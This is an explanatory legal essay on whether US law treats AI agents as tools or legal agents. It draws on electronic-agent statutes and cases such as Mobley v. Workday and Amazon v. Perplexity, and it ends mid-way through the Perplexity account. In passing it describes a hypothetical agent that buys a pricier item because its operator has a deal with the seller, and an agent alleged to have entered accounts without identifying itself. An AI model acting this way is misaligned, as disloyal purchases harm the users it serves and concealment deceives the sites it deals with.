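# Tool or Agent: How Tax, Securities, Medical Device and Agency Law Classify Software That Acts

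## What does the law mean by a tool, and what by an agent?

Many legal duties fall only on those who do a particular thing, such as preparing tax returns for pay or trading securities for customers. When software does that work, courts and regulators have to decide whether it is a passive tool, like a pocket calculator, or whether its activity creates legal duties and, if so, for whom. In the United States, the tests come mainly from agency law (the rules on when one person acts for another), tax law, securities regulation and medical device regulation. Lawmakers and judges wrote most of these tests before the arrival of AI agents, which are software that takes actions towards a goal with limited human direction. The term "AI agent" comes from computer science, and calling software an agent does not determine its legal status.

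Two American decisions on software sound contradictory. In *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985), the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, treated the seller of a computer program as having prepared its customer's tax return. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called an AI agent that the company Perplexity had built into its web browser "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

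### Two different questions

Both decisions can stand because the tax officials and the judges were answering different questions. The judges had to decide whether the software was itself a legal actor, something that can owe a duty or break a statute. They had to because the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, and they read "whoever" to mean a person.

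The other question is whether a person behind the software becomes a regulated actor because of what the software does. The IRS dealt only with this question. The seller was clearly a person, so officials looked at whether its program gave customers substantive tax instructions or only mechanical help. Most tests in tax and securities law likewise measure what a human being or company does, including what they do through a machine. Medical device law is a partial exception because regulators classify the product, but the duties still fall on the firm that makes it.

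Calling software a tool therefore does not settle whom the law treats as having acted. The candidates often include the supplier, which makes or runs the software; the deployer, the organisation that puts it to work; and the user, the person it works for. The Ninth Circuit judges chose the user over the supplier because the user's browser communicated with Amazon's computers and Perplexity's servers never did, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The IRS, by contrast, attributed the software's acts to the supplier.

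Lawyers at Ropes & Gray say it is unsettled whether the line between tool and person will hold as AI agents become more autonomous. Even if the line moves, the people behind the software are unlikely to escape liability. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a California statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

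### The basic legal terms

In law, a *person* is an entity that can hold rights and duties. The general definitions in the US Code extend the word to corporations, partnerships and other associations as well as individuals. A bakery that trades as a company can own an oven, sign a lease and pay a fine, but its delivery van cannot. The boundary can differ between fields of law. Deborah DeMott points out in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that maritime law makes ships themselves liable in some instances, while agency law treats a ship as a mere instrument.

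A *legal agent* is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*, is subject to the principal's control, and can change the principal's legal position. The standard American definition, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires the principal to show that the agent is to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and requires the agent to consent. Suppose Anna asks her friend Ben to bid for a bicycle at an auction in her name. Ben agrees, bids $200 and wins. Anna now owes the seller $200.

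*Attribution* is the legal step that assigns an act to a particular person. When a shop assistant sells a coat, the law treats the sale as the shop's. DeMott lists other things that the law attributes to the principal, including the agent's knowledge and, in some cases, responsibility for the agent's wrongs.

An *instrumentality* is a thing through which a person acts, so that its effects count as that person's acts. If a buyer faxes an order, placing the order is the buyer's act, not the fax machine's. DeMott classes computer programs as instrumentalities, along with typewriters, calculators and fax machines, even when the programs malfunction in ways that neither designer nor user expected.

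*Discretion* is the power to choose between courses of action that instructions leave open. Ben has discretion if Anna tells him to find a decent bicycle for under $300. A *ministerial* or *mechanical* act carries out someone else's decision and leaves nothing of substance to choose. Ben's act is ministerial if Anna has already paid for lot 14 and sends him to collect it. The distinction is old in American law. In Kendall v. United States (1838), the Postmaster General had to credit mail contractors with a sum that another official had already fixed, and the Supreme Court called this act "purely ministerial". In Mississippi v. Johnson (1867), Chief Justice Salmon Chase described a ministerial duty as one in which "nothing is left to discretion".

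In 1975, the US Department of Labor explained who counts as a fiduciary of a pension or benefit plan, meaning someone with a legal duty to manage the plan loyally and prudently. In its examples, a "benefit supervisor" who calculates each member's payment from a written formula and passes the figure to an administrator for approval is not a fiduciary. A benefit supervisor who has the final say on disputed claims is a fiduciary. Neither the job title nor the difficulty of the calculations affects the classification.

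*A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"*, a Tulane Law Review article about government agencies, distinguishes discretion from difficulty. An official may find it hard to establish whether a new employee is seventeen or nineteen, but only one answer is right, so the official exercises no discretion in finding it. On that view, a program that applies a tax rule to a customer's figures has no discretion either. The IRS nevertheless regarded such a program as more than mechanical help, whereas the Department of Labor counts applying eligibility rules and calculating benefits as ministerial work, provided that someone else made the rules. The two fields draw the line between mechanical and substantive work in different places, and a seller can become a regulated actor through a program that has no discretion.

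### What follows from the classification

The classification matters because it determines which legal obligations apply. A paid tax return preparer must give the customer a copy of the return and keep a record of it, and can face penalties for negligent errors and criminal sanctions for unlawfully disclosing the customer's information. A firm classified as a securities broker generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission before doing business. The maker of a medical device may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. A foreign company can owe tax in a country where its activities, or those of someone acting for it, amount to carrying on business.

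A legal agent also owes the principal duties, which under the American Law Institute's rules include being loyal, obeying lawful instructions and not using the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own ends. Software cannot owe such duties, so any similar protection for the user has to come from duties on the supplier or deployer.

Liability for harm changes too, and the label "tool" does not always favour the software's user. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless, but not for wrongs they commit on a wholly independent venture. DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on such a venture. The program's user cannot disown a transaction because the program malfunctioned. But after an accident, a person who used a tool can often defend themselves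 on the ground that they used it with reasonable care, a defence that is not available to the employer of a careless worker.

### How an AI agent differs from a fixed program

A fixed program follows steps that its programmers wrote in advance. Tax software of the 1980s took in figures, applied the rules in its code and printed a form. The same figures always produced the same form, and if the form was wrong, a programmer could look for the faulty rule.

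Most AI agents run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The supplier connects the model to other software, such as a browser, a payment service or a set of files. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, for example a search. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action, and so on until the model signals a stop. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance* summarises guidance from American and allied cybersecurity agencies on systems of this kind, in which each AI agent has its own permissions and memory and can edit files or fill in forms. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act of 2026 as covering similar systems, namely programs that plan, act and use other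 software to complete a task rather than answer a single prompt.

Software that acts without a person's involvement in the moment predates AI agents. The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute of 2000 on electronic signatures, already had the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts an action or responds to a record without a person's review at the time. An automatic reordering system fits that description. AI agents are new in that their suppliers, unlike the programmers of a reordering system, do not write down the steps.

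An AI agent may also take different steps when it gets the same task twice. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave 200 factual questions to agents built on four models and ran each agent ten times per question. The agents could only search for a document, open it, or answer, yet ten runs on one question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least and Llama 3.1 70B most. Agents were right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where they took no more than two different sequences, and 41 to 65% of the time where they took four or more, though harder questions account for much of that gap.

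Mehta tested models from 2025 or earlier at a setting that allows some randomness, so the exact figures will not carry over to current systems. A household assistant, however, can take far more than three actions, and some of them cost money or cannot be undone. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives duplicate emails and conflicting calendar entries as examples of what a second run might produce. For regulators, part of the problem is proof, because varying sequences of actions make it harder to audit whether an agent complied with the rules (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

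Whether an AI agent has something like discretion depends on how much its instructions leave open, not on whether its output varies. A die's results vary too, though it chooses nothing. A supplier or user can leave more or less open for the same model.

### The running example

A household assistant can show how much difference the instructions make. One company builds it and runs it for families, who pay a monthly fee, so the supplier and the deployer are the same firm. The assistant prepares the family's tax return, invests their savings, handles repeat prescriptions and buys household goods. It can run in four settings.

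1. It answers or calculates on request.
2. It recommends, and waits for the user's approval of each action.
3. It acts alone inside fixed limits.
4. It receives a goal and chooses its own actions.

| Job | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | Calculates one deduction | Drafts the return and files it once the user approves | Files alone if the only income is wages and bank interest | "Keep our tax as low as the law allows": selects deductions and filing choices, then files |
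| Savings | Works out what a monthly deposit would grow to | Proposes each purchase and waits | Buys two funds the user has named, up to $500 a month | "Build a house deposit in five years": selects the investments and when to trade |
| Prescriptions | Works out when the tablets will run out | Drafts a repeat request and waits | Requests the same drug and dose when a week's supply is left | "Keep my blood pressure under control": decides when to reorder and when to ask the doctor for a change |
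| Goods | Compares prices | Fills a basket and waits | Orders from a fixed list, up to $150 a week | "Keep the house stocked": selects goods, shops and quantities |

In setting 1 the assistant is hardly an AI agent, since it takes no action outside the conversation. In setting 2 the user decides on every action before it happens, although a user who approves forty requests a week may not read them all. Setting 3 removes that individual approval, but an ordinary fixed program could do most of what the table shows for it, much as a bank carries out a standing order. The software chooses the means as well as carrying them out only in setting 4. A family might well use several settings at once, such as setting 3 for groceries and setting 2 for the tax return.

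The company, the model, the family and the fee are the same in all four settings. If a legal test gives a different result in setting 4 than in setting 2, the reason is the assistant's greater freedom to act.

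## Can a computer program be an agent in law?

In American law a computer program cannot be a legal agent, because only a person can be one. Commercial statutes nevertheless let programs make binding contracts and call such programs "electronic agents". The rules are consistent because the statutes treat an electronic agent as its user's tool. Legal scholars disagree about whether that treatment still works for software that chooses its own means.

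### What agency requires

The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship that requires the principal's assent, the agent's consent and the principal's control, and that lets the agent change the principal's legal position. The household assistant in setting 4 can match much of this definition in practice.

A family that types "keep the house stocked" and connects a bank card has shown that it wants the assistant to act for it. The family also has control in the Institute's sense, because it can check the assistant's work, give new instructions and end the arrangement. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, see software as having an advantage over human agents on control, because a programmer can require it to report information and leave it little room to disobey.

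A legal agent's authority covers what the principal's words imply as well as what they state, judged by what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant chooses FedEx at $150 over two other services at $100 and $75. The choice is probably within the assistant's authority, since the employer stressed urgency and set no limit on cost. An AI agent given the same instruction would face the same choice, and a court could ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood without deciding whether software has beliefs.

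Consent is harder to establish. Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human being. However, for consent, the Institute's definition requires only that the agent "manifests assent", and a software assistant can reply that it will take care of the shopping. But that reply commits nobody, because software cannot owe the duties that an agent takes on by agreeing.

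The person requirement excludes software, whatever its abilities. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020) that, under the Institute's rules, only an individual, a government body or another entity with the legal capacity to have rights and duties counts as a person. The Institute's commentary and DeMott both classify computer programs as instrumentalities.

The commentary treats animals in the same way. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, retell its example of an owner who trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop and pays the shop afterwards. The owner owes money for the beer, although the dog is not the owner's agent. A child, however, can be an agent. If a parent gives a child internet access, the child's purchases can bind the parent, but the computer the child uses is still only an instrumentality.

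The Institute qualified its statement about programs with the words "at present". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, infers that advances in technology could lead to a different rule, and notes that the commentary cites a single article in support of its position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Powell adds that the Institute seems to have had only simple automated programs in mind. But the test is legal capacity, which a legislature or a court would have to grant, however capable the software becomes.

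### The electronic agent

The main American rules on contracts made by programs come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to enact. According to the law firm Proskauer, in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia. Much like the federal E-SIGN Act, it defines an electronic agent as any automated tool that starts an action or answers an electronic record, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual".

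The drafters illustrate the definition of an electronic agent with a carmaker whose computer sends an order to a supplier when incoming information falls within preset limits. If the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment, both firms have acted through electronic agents. If an employee at the supplier reviews the order instead, only the carmaker's side is automated. A person who buys a book from an online shop also deals with an electronic agent, because the shop takes and confirms the order automatically.

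Contract law normally requires an intention to make a deal, but in the carmaker's case no human being may know that a deal exists. Section 14 of the Act covers this situation. In the version that the Maine Legislature, for example, enacted in its commercial code as *Automated transaction*, the interaction of two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. In a comment that Seng and Tan quote, the drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. If the household assistant orders paper towels at 3 a.m. and the shop's system accepts, the family and the shop have a contract.

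The drafters' comment describes an electronic agent as a machine and a tool, and makes its user responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. Despite the name, the drafters did not mean to create a new kind of legal agent. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", perhaps within the useful life of the Act, and wrote that courts may then interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities. They did not explain what a court should do differently. The definition's ordinary wording already covers an AI agent, since it does not require the program to follow preset steps.

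The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) as a template for national legislation, so the rules have no force until a country enacts them. The Model Law avoids the word "agent" and instead defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Such a system may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, or non-deterministic. The definition therefore covers AI agents without courts having to extend it, and the UN Information Service (2024) lists artificial intelligence among the techniques the Model Law is meant to support.

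The Model Law also has an article on actions that the parties did not expect, while the American Act largely leaves mistakes to general contract law. For household assistants, the closest equivalent is a set of model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) reports that the European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legal reforms, adopted those rules in 2025.

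### Three cases about machines that erred

Courts held people to contracts made by machines long before these statutes. Seng and Tan cite a 1933 American decision about a coin-operated gas meter, in which the court found a contract of sale although no human had taken part. Harder cases arise when the machine does something its owner did not want.

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver let his car insurance lapse, had an accident, and then paid the premium. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm called this a computer error and did not want to be bound by it. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the company to the reinstatement. The judges reasoned that a computer works only on its programmers' instructions and that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault". They attributed the reinstatement to oversights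 by State Farm's employees.

That reasoning suits an AI agent less well than a program whose rules someone wrote down, because an agent's bad purchase may not trace back to any faulty instruction. The outcome would probably be the same under the later statutes, though, since they make the user responsible for the program's acts without requiring anyone to find the human error.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where the trading firm B2C2 traded using a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. Its system then bought the cryptocurrency ether at the best price on offer to close out customers who had borrowed it. The only offers left were B2C2's, at about ten bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's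 programmer had set that price as a fallback for times when the program lacked market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued in its defence that its customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake about the terms can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, but nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades took place. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price, and had meant to profit from the mistake. He had not, so the trades stood. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

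The majority were dealing with deterministic programs, and their approach needs a person who fixed the price or the pricing rule. In setting 4 there may be no such person. The supplier's engineers never considered the price of paper towels, and the family only asked for a stocked house. Mance's approach would be easier to apply, because it does not depend on what anyone had in mind beforehand.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

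Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted by Desai and Riedl). It rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all of the site. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which the customer relied.

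The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, because a company is generally liable for false statements that its staff make to customers in the course of their work. If the chatbot had been a legal person, Moffatt could have sued it too, but it would have had no money, and its personhood alone would not have released the airline from liability.

### Is the tool the right model?

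Seng and Tan, two law professors writing in Singapore and Hong Kong, argue that the law only needs to treat a program as its user's instrumentality. In their view, a contract made through a program is the user's own act, so no agent is needed. When a program causes an accident, courts can ask whether the user took reasonable care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring it. Agency law would not spare courts the technical evidence, because they would still have to understand a program's algorithms to decide whether it had exceeded its authority.

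Part of Seng and Tan's case is now out of date. In 2021 they wrote that no existing AI could handle an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including new ones, and that all of it was confined to its programming. Kolt replies that it is no longer accurate to describe AI agents as programmed machines, and general-purpose models now solve new problems in many fields. But Seng and Tan also argue that even conscious software could not be a legal agent until the law recognised it as a person, and that argument does not depend on the state of the technology.

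Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the main case for treating programs as legal agents in a 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They propose that a program could have authority to make contracts for its operator without needing legal personality, rights, property or a vote. They compare the program to a child who can bind a parent to a contract but lacks the capacity to bind itself.

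This proposal is attractive because an agent's authority has limits. Suppose the household assistant, told to arrange dinner for a party, orders a thousand pizzas, an example that Desai and Riedl take from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. If the assistant is a tool, the order is the family's, and they must rely on the law of mistake to get out of it. If the assistant is a legal agent, the family can argue that it had no authority to place the order, because nobody could reasonably have believed the family wanted a thousand pizzas.

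The pizzeria would bear the cost. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the seller can often claim against the agent personally, but Seng and Tan point out that a seller cannot enforce such a claim against software. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, concludes that agency law stops being useful at the point where AI becomes most autonomous and opaque. Courts could protect some sellers through the doctrine of apparent authority, which applies when a seller reasonably relies on the impression a principal has given of the agent's authority. But for an order of a thousand pizzas from a private house, a court might well find that the pizzeria should have checked. The law of mistake might lead to a similar result, depending on what the pizzeria knew, so the choice of theory may matter less than it seems for an extreme order.

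Whether a program is a tool or an agent matters more for moderate errors, such as an assistant that pays $90 for a $60 coffee grinder. The shop has no reason to suspect a mistake, and it is hard to see why the shop should bear the loss when the family chose the assistant. Chopra and White object that the tool theory then makes the user responsible for every kind of error, including malfunctions that only the operator could have prevented. Seng and Tan answer with the example of an eBay auction, in which they count three programs, one each for the seller, the bidder and the platform. A bidder who enters the wrong maximum bears that error, while eBay is responsible for malfunctions because it develops and operates all three programs. This answer is convincing for eBay, but less so for a household assistant that buys from an unrelated shop. The family then has to pay the shop first and recover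 the money from the assistant's supplier, whose terms of service may limit the claim.

Powell would go further than Chopra and White and recognise autonomous systems as persons under agency law. Failing that, Powell suggests using law professor Shawn Bayern's proposal, in which software controls a limited liability company that has no human members. The company is a person, so it can be an agent. Powell concedes that legislatures could prevent this by amending their company statutes. Such a company would also protect the pizzeria only if it had money, so Seng and Tan want any grant of personhood to come with a practical way to meet liabilities.

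Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong when one party acts for another, but does not argue that AI agents are legal agents. A user may not know what an AI agent can do or what it has done. Instructions leave gaps, as when a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform without naming the platform or the permitted methods. The AI agent may serve someone else's interests, or pass work to other AI agents. Agency law has rules for each of these problems, but they assume the agent is human. For example, agents must tell the principal relevant facts they know, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a language model "knows". Pay and penalties may not influence software, and users may be unable to monitor an AI agent that works at great speed and scale.

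Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals, although agency law also protects the third parties who deal with agents. They would treat the law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Much online commerce runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. An AI agent told to buy two pints of blueberries at under $4 each cannot do so unless the shop's system allows it, so the shop can set limits that no human agent could ignore. Engineers can also train models to respect human values, which is known as value alignment. In their earlier paper *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai add that this training should include loyalty. Their example of disloyalty is an AI agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys at $450 because the firm that runs it has a deal with the seller.

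Engineering of this kind has two weaknesses as a substitute for law. First, some AI agents do not use the seller's interface. As Kolt describes, OpenAI's Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser as a human shopper would, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* arose because a seller objected to such an agent. Second, the supplier must be willing to use the engineering. A supplier that earns commission on the $450 sale has a reason not to train its AI agent to prefer the $425 one. If it does not, the buyer needs a legal claim to the difference.

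*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Inyoung Cheong and co-authors, warns against borrowing from agency law. A human agent normally takes instructions from one principal, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user. When instructions conflict, the developer's usually override the user's. The paper concludes that an AI agent cannot give the user the undivided loyalty that agency law demands. Users who hear the word "agent" may still expect that loyalty, while suppliers narrow their own duties through terms of service.

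Some of this divided loyalty is harmless. A model that refuses to hide a crack in the wall from house buyers behaves as a human estate agent should, because agents need only obey lawful instructions. The commercial conflicts are more serious, but agency law can cover them if the supplier itself is the legal agent. Cheong and co-authors accept that an imaginary literary agency using AI agents to pitch manuscripts would be the author's agent, fully responsible for what its software does. A supplier is a legal person, can consent and can pay damages. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court allowed a claim to proceed against a software supplier as the agent of employers. The requirement that an agent be a person therefore excludes the program but not necessarily the company behind it.

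### The two tests in the four settings

For the household assistant, the person requirement gives one answer throughout, and the definition of an electronic agent gives two.

| Setting | Is the assistant a legal agent? | Is it the family's electronic agent towards shops, banks and others? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers or calculates on request | No, not a person | No, it takes no action towards them |
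| 2. Recommends and waits for approval | No, not a person | Probably not, since the user acts before each order |
| 3. Acts alone inside fixed limits | No, not a person | Yes |
| 4. Receives a goal and chooses its own actions | No, not a person | Yes |

The Act's wording creates a problem in Setting 2. Its definition of an electronic agent requires that there be no review and no action by an individual. A user who approves forty requests a week without reading them has not reviewed them, but each click is still an action, so the assistant probably falls outside the definition. The Act's separate definition of an automated transaction refers only to review. A court could therefore find that an unread approval led to an automated transaction without an electronic agent.

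The practical difference is small because the family has to pay either way. The click commits the family in setting 2, and the assistant's order does in setting 3. The definition is meant to remove doubt about whether a contract exists when nobody was watching, not to decide how much freedom a program should have.

This is also why the answer stays the same in setting 4. An assistant that reorders the same coffee from a fixed list and one that selects the coffee, the shop and the quantity are both electronic agents. UNCITRAL's definition gives the same result, because it also depends on whether a human being has to review or intervene. Under the American Act, a court that wanted to treat the two assistants differently would have to rely on the drafters' comment about programs that act autonomously.

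## When software acts, is the act the user's or the supplier's?

Under the rules on electronic agents, a family that shops through the household assistant must pay the shop. The rules leave open whether the law also treats the company that supplies the assistant as having acted, which could make it liable to people outside the family. Two American cases give different tests for this. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal trial judge in California allowed a claim against a software supplier because its customers had allegedly given it a job that they would normally do themselves. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the federal appeals court that reviews that judge's decisions sided with a software supplier because the user's computer, not the supplier's, had accessed Amazon's computers.

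### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used it. All of them turned him down, often within minutes and often before anyone had opened his file. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers, under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

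Those statutes put duties on employers, and Workday had never been Mobley's employer. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main statute, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the age and disability statutes have similar wording. Mobley argued that Workday was the agent of the companies that used its software. Workday is a company, so it met the Restatement's requirement that a legal agent be a person.

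In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Those concern practices that disproportionately shut out a protected group, whatever the motive. Her test was whether employers had delegated to Workday a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, and on Mobley's account they had. She wrote that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating a function to a human from delegating it to an automated system.

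Lin illustrated the limit of the test with an employer who sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet program and filters out everyone over forty. The program's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion and the program only applied it. Only the employer would be liable. Automation alone therefore cannot make a supplier an agent, since the spreadsheet removes people just as automatically as Workday's software allegedly did.

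She also worried that a narrower reading would leave nobody liable for some discrimination. She imagined a supplier that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and does not tell the employers who use it. The employers would not intend to discriminate, and the supplier would fall outside the statute if it were not an agent. That gap exists for intentional discrimination, but Mobley's surviving claims are for disparate impact, which an employer can be liable for without any bad motive. He could have sued the employers, but in practice that would have taken more than a hundred lawsuits over one piece of software.

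In May 2025 Lin provisionally certified the age claim as a collective action, which other applicants can join. She found that the applicants had in common the employers' use of Workday's system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In July she extended the collective to HiredScore, which Workday had acquired in 2024. To keep a customer's applicants out of the collective, Workday has to show that the software gave that customer no scores or rankings, or that the customer did not screen anyone with them.

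Workday has tried to narrow the case in 2026. On 6 March Lin rejected its argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Workday had relied in part on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' duty to defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Bussing (2026) argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that *Loper Bright* still allows a court to agree with an agency. Workday got some claims under California law dismissed because the plaintiffs, who lived elsewhere, had not connected their cases to the state.

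On 22 June Lin let the California claims back in, after the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening from its California headquarters. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026), she also refused to make Workday's liability depend on that of its customers. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the activities that the state's discrimination law regulates. The plaintiffs had also added a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff. Lin struck this out only because they had no permission to add it.

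Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported in July that the court had refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim. Both sides are still gathering evidence. Judge Lin has said what would make Workday an agent but has not found that it is one, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

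### How much of the decision must the supplier make?

A legal agent must be subject to the principal's control, and an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them being applied. Workday can therefore argue that it is an independent contractor rather than an agent. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override a rejection. Under the American Law Institute's commentary, someone can also be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgment. The employer gives up the screening itself but keeps general powers over the supplier, an arrangement Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion".

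This explains how Workday can be an agent, but not why the maker of a spreadsheet is not one. A spreadsheet's user can also cancel the licence, change the settings and ignore the results. If nearly every software customer has this kind of control, then agents differ from suppliers of tools only in that customers delegate decisions to them.

Chang accepts that the delegated decision marks the boundary, and measures it by "decisional weight". A firm that supplies a database of candidates without scoring them has none, while a firm whose software rejects people before any recruiter sees them has a great deal. Software that recommends candidates falls in between. Chang would call its supplier an agent if recruiters could reject the recommendations but almost never do, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. Applicants rarely know how recruiters behave, so Chang suggests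 looking for outward signs, such as rejections that arrive faster than anyone could read a file, or a supplier's advertised savings in recruiters' time.

The approach usefully disregards a human signature that means nothing, but it also makes a supplier's status depend on its customers' habits. With the same product, Workday could be the agent of an employer whose recruiters click through every list but not of one whose recruiters read the applications, and it might not know which kind of employer it was dealing with.

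Under Chang's theory, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to run does not become the agent of an employer that installs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. OpenAI was likewise not the journalist's agent in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. The journalist wrote the prompt, read ChatGPT's false statement and recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false, so he kept the power to decide what to believe and publish.

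Chang also argues that the theory can survive a change of government policy. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these statutes, supported Mobley in 2024 and withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. But the Supreme Court held in 1992 that when Congress leaves a term with a settled common-law meaning undefined, courts should normally give it that meaning. "Agent" is such a term. In *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to find a statute's best meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation, which include this rule. The argument is convincing because Lin did not base her reading of "agent" on deference to the Commission.

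Chang's appeal to "convergence across three independent drafters" is weaker, because the three may not have been independent. They are Lin, Mobley's lawyers and the California Civil Rights Council. Since October 2025 the Council's regulations have counted as an agent anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system. But the Council finalised that wording after Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers had an obvious reason to plead their case in her terms.

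### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the model that directs the Assistant runs on Perplexity's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the judges' account of how the parts communicate, which for a purchase is roughly as follows:

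1. The user tells the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it on the user's screen.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, together with the user's instructions.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction on what to do next.
5. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, the browser requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle starts again.

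Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop, tried to block the Assistant by technical means, and sued in November 2025. Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the company had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

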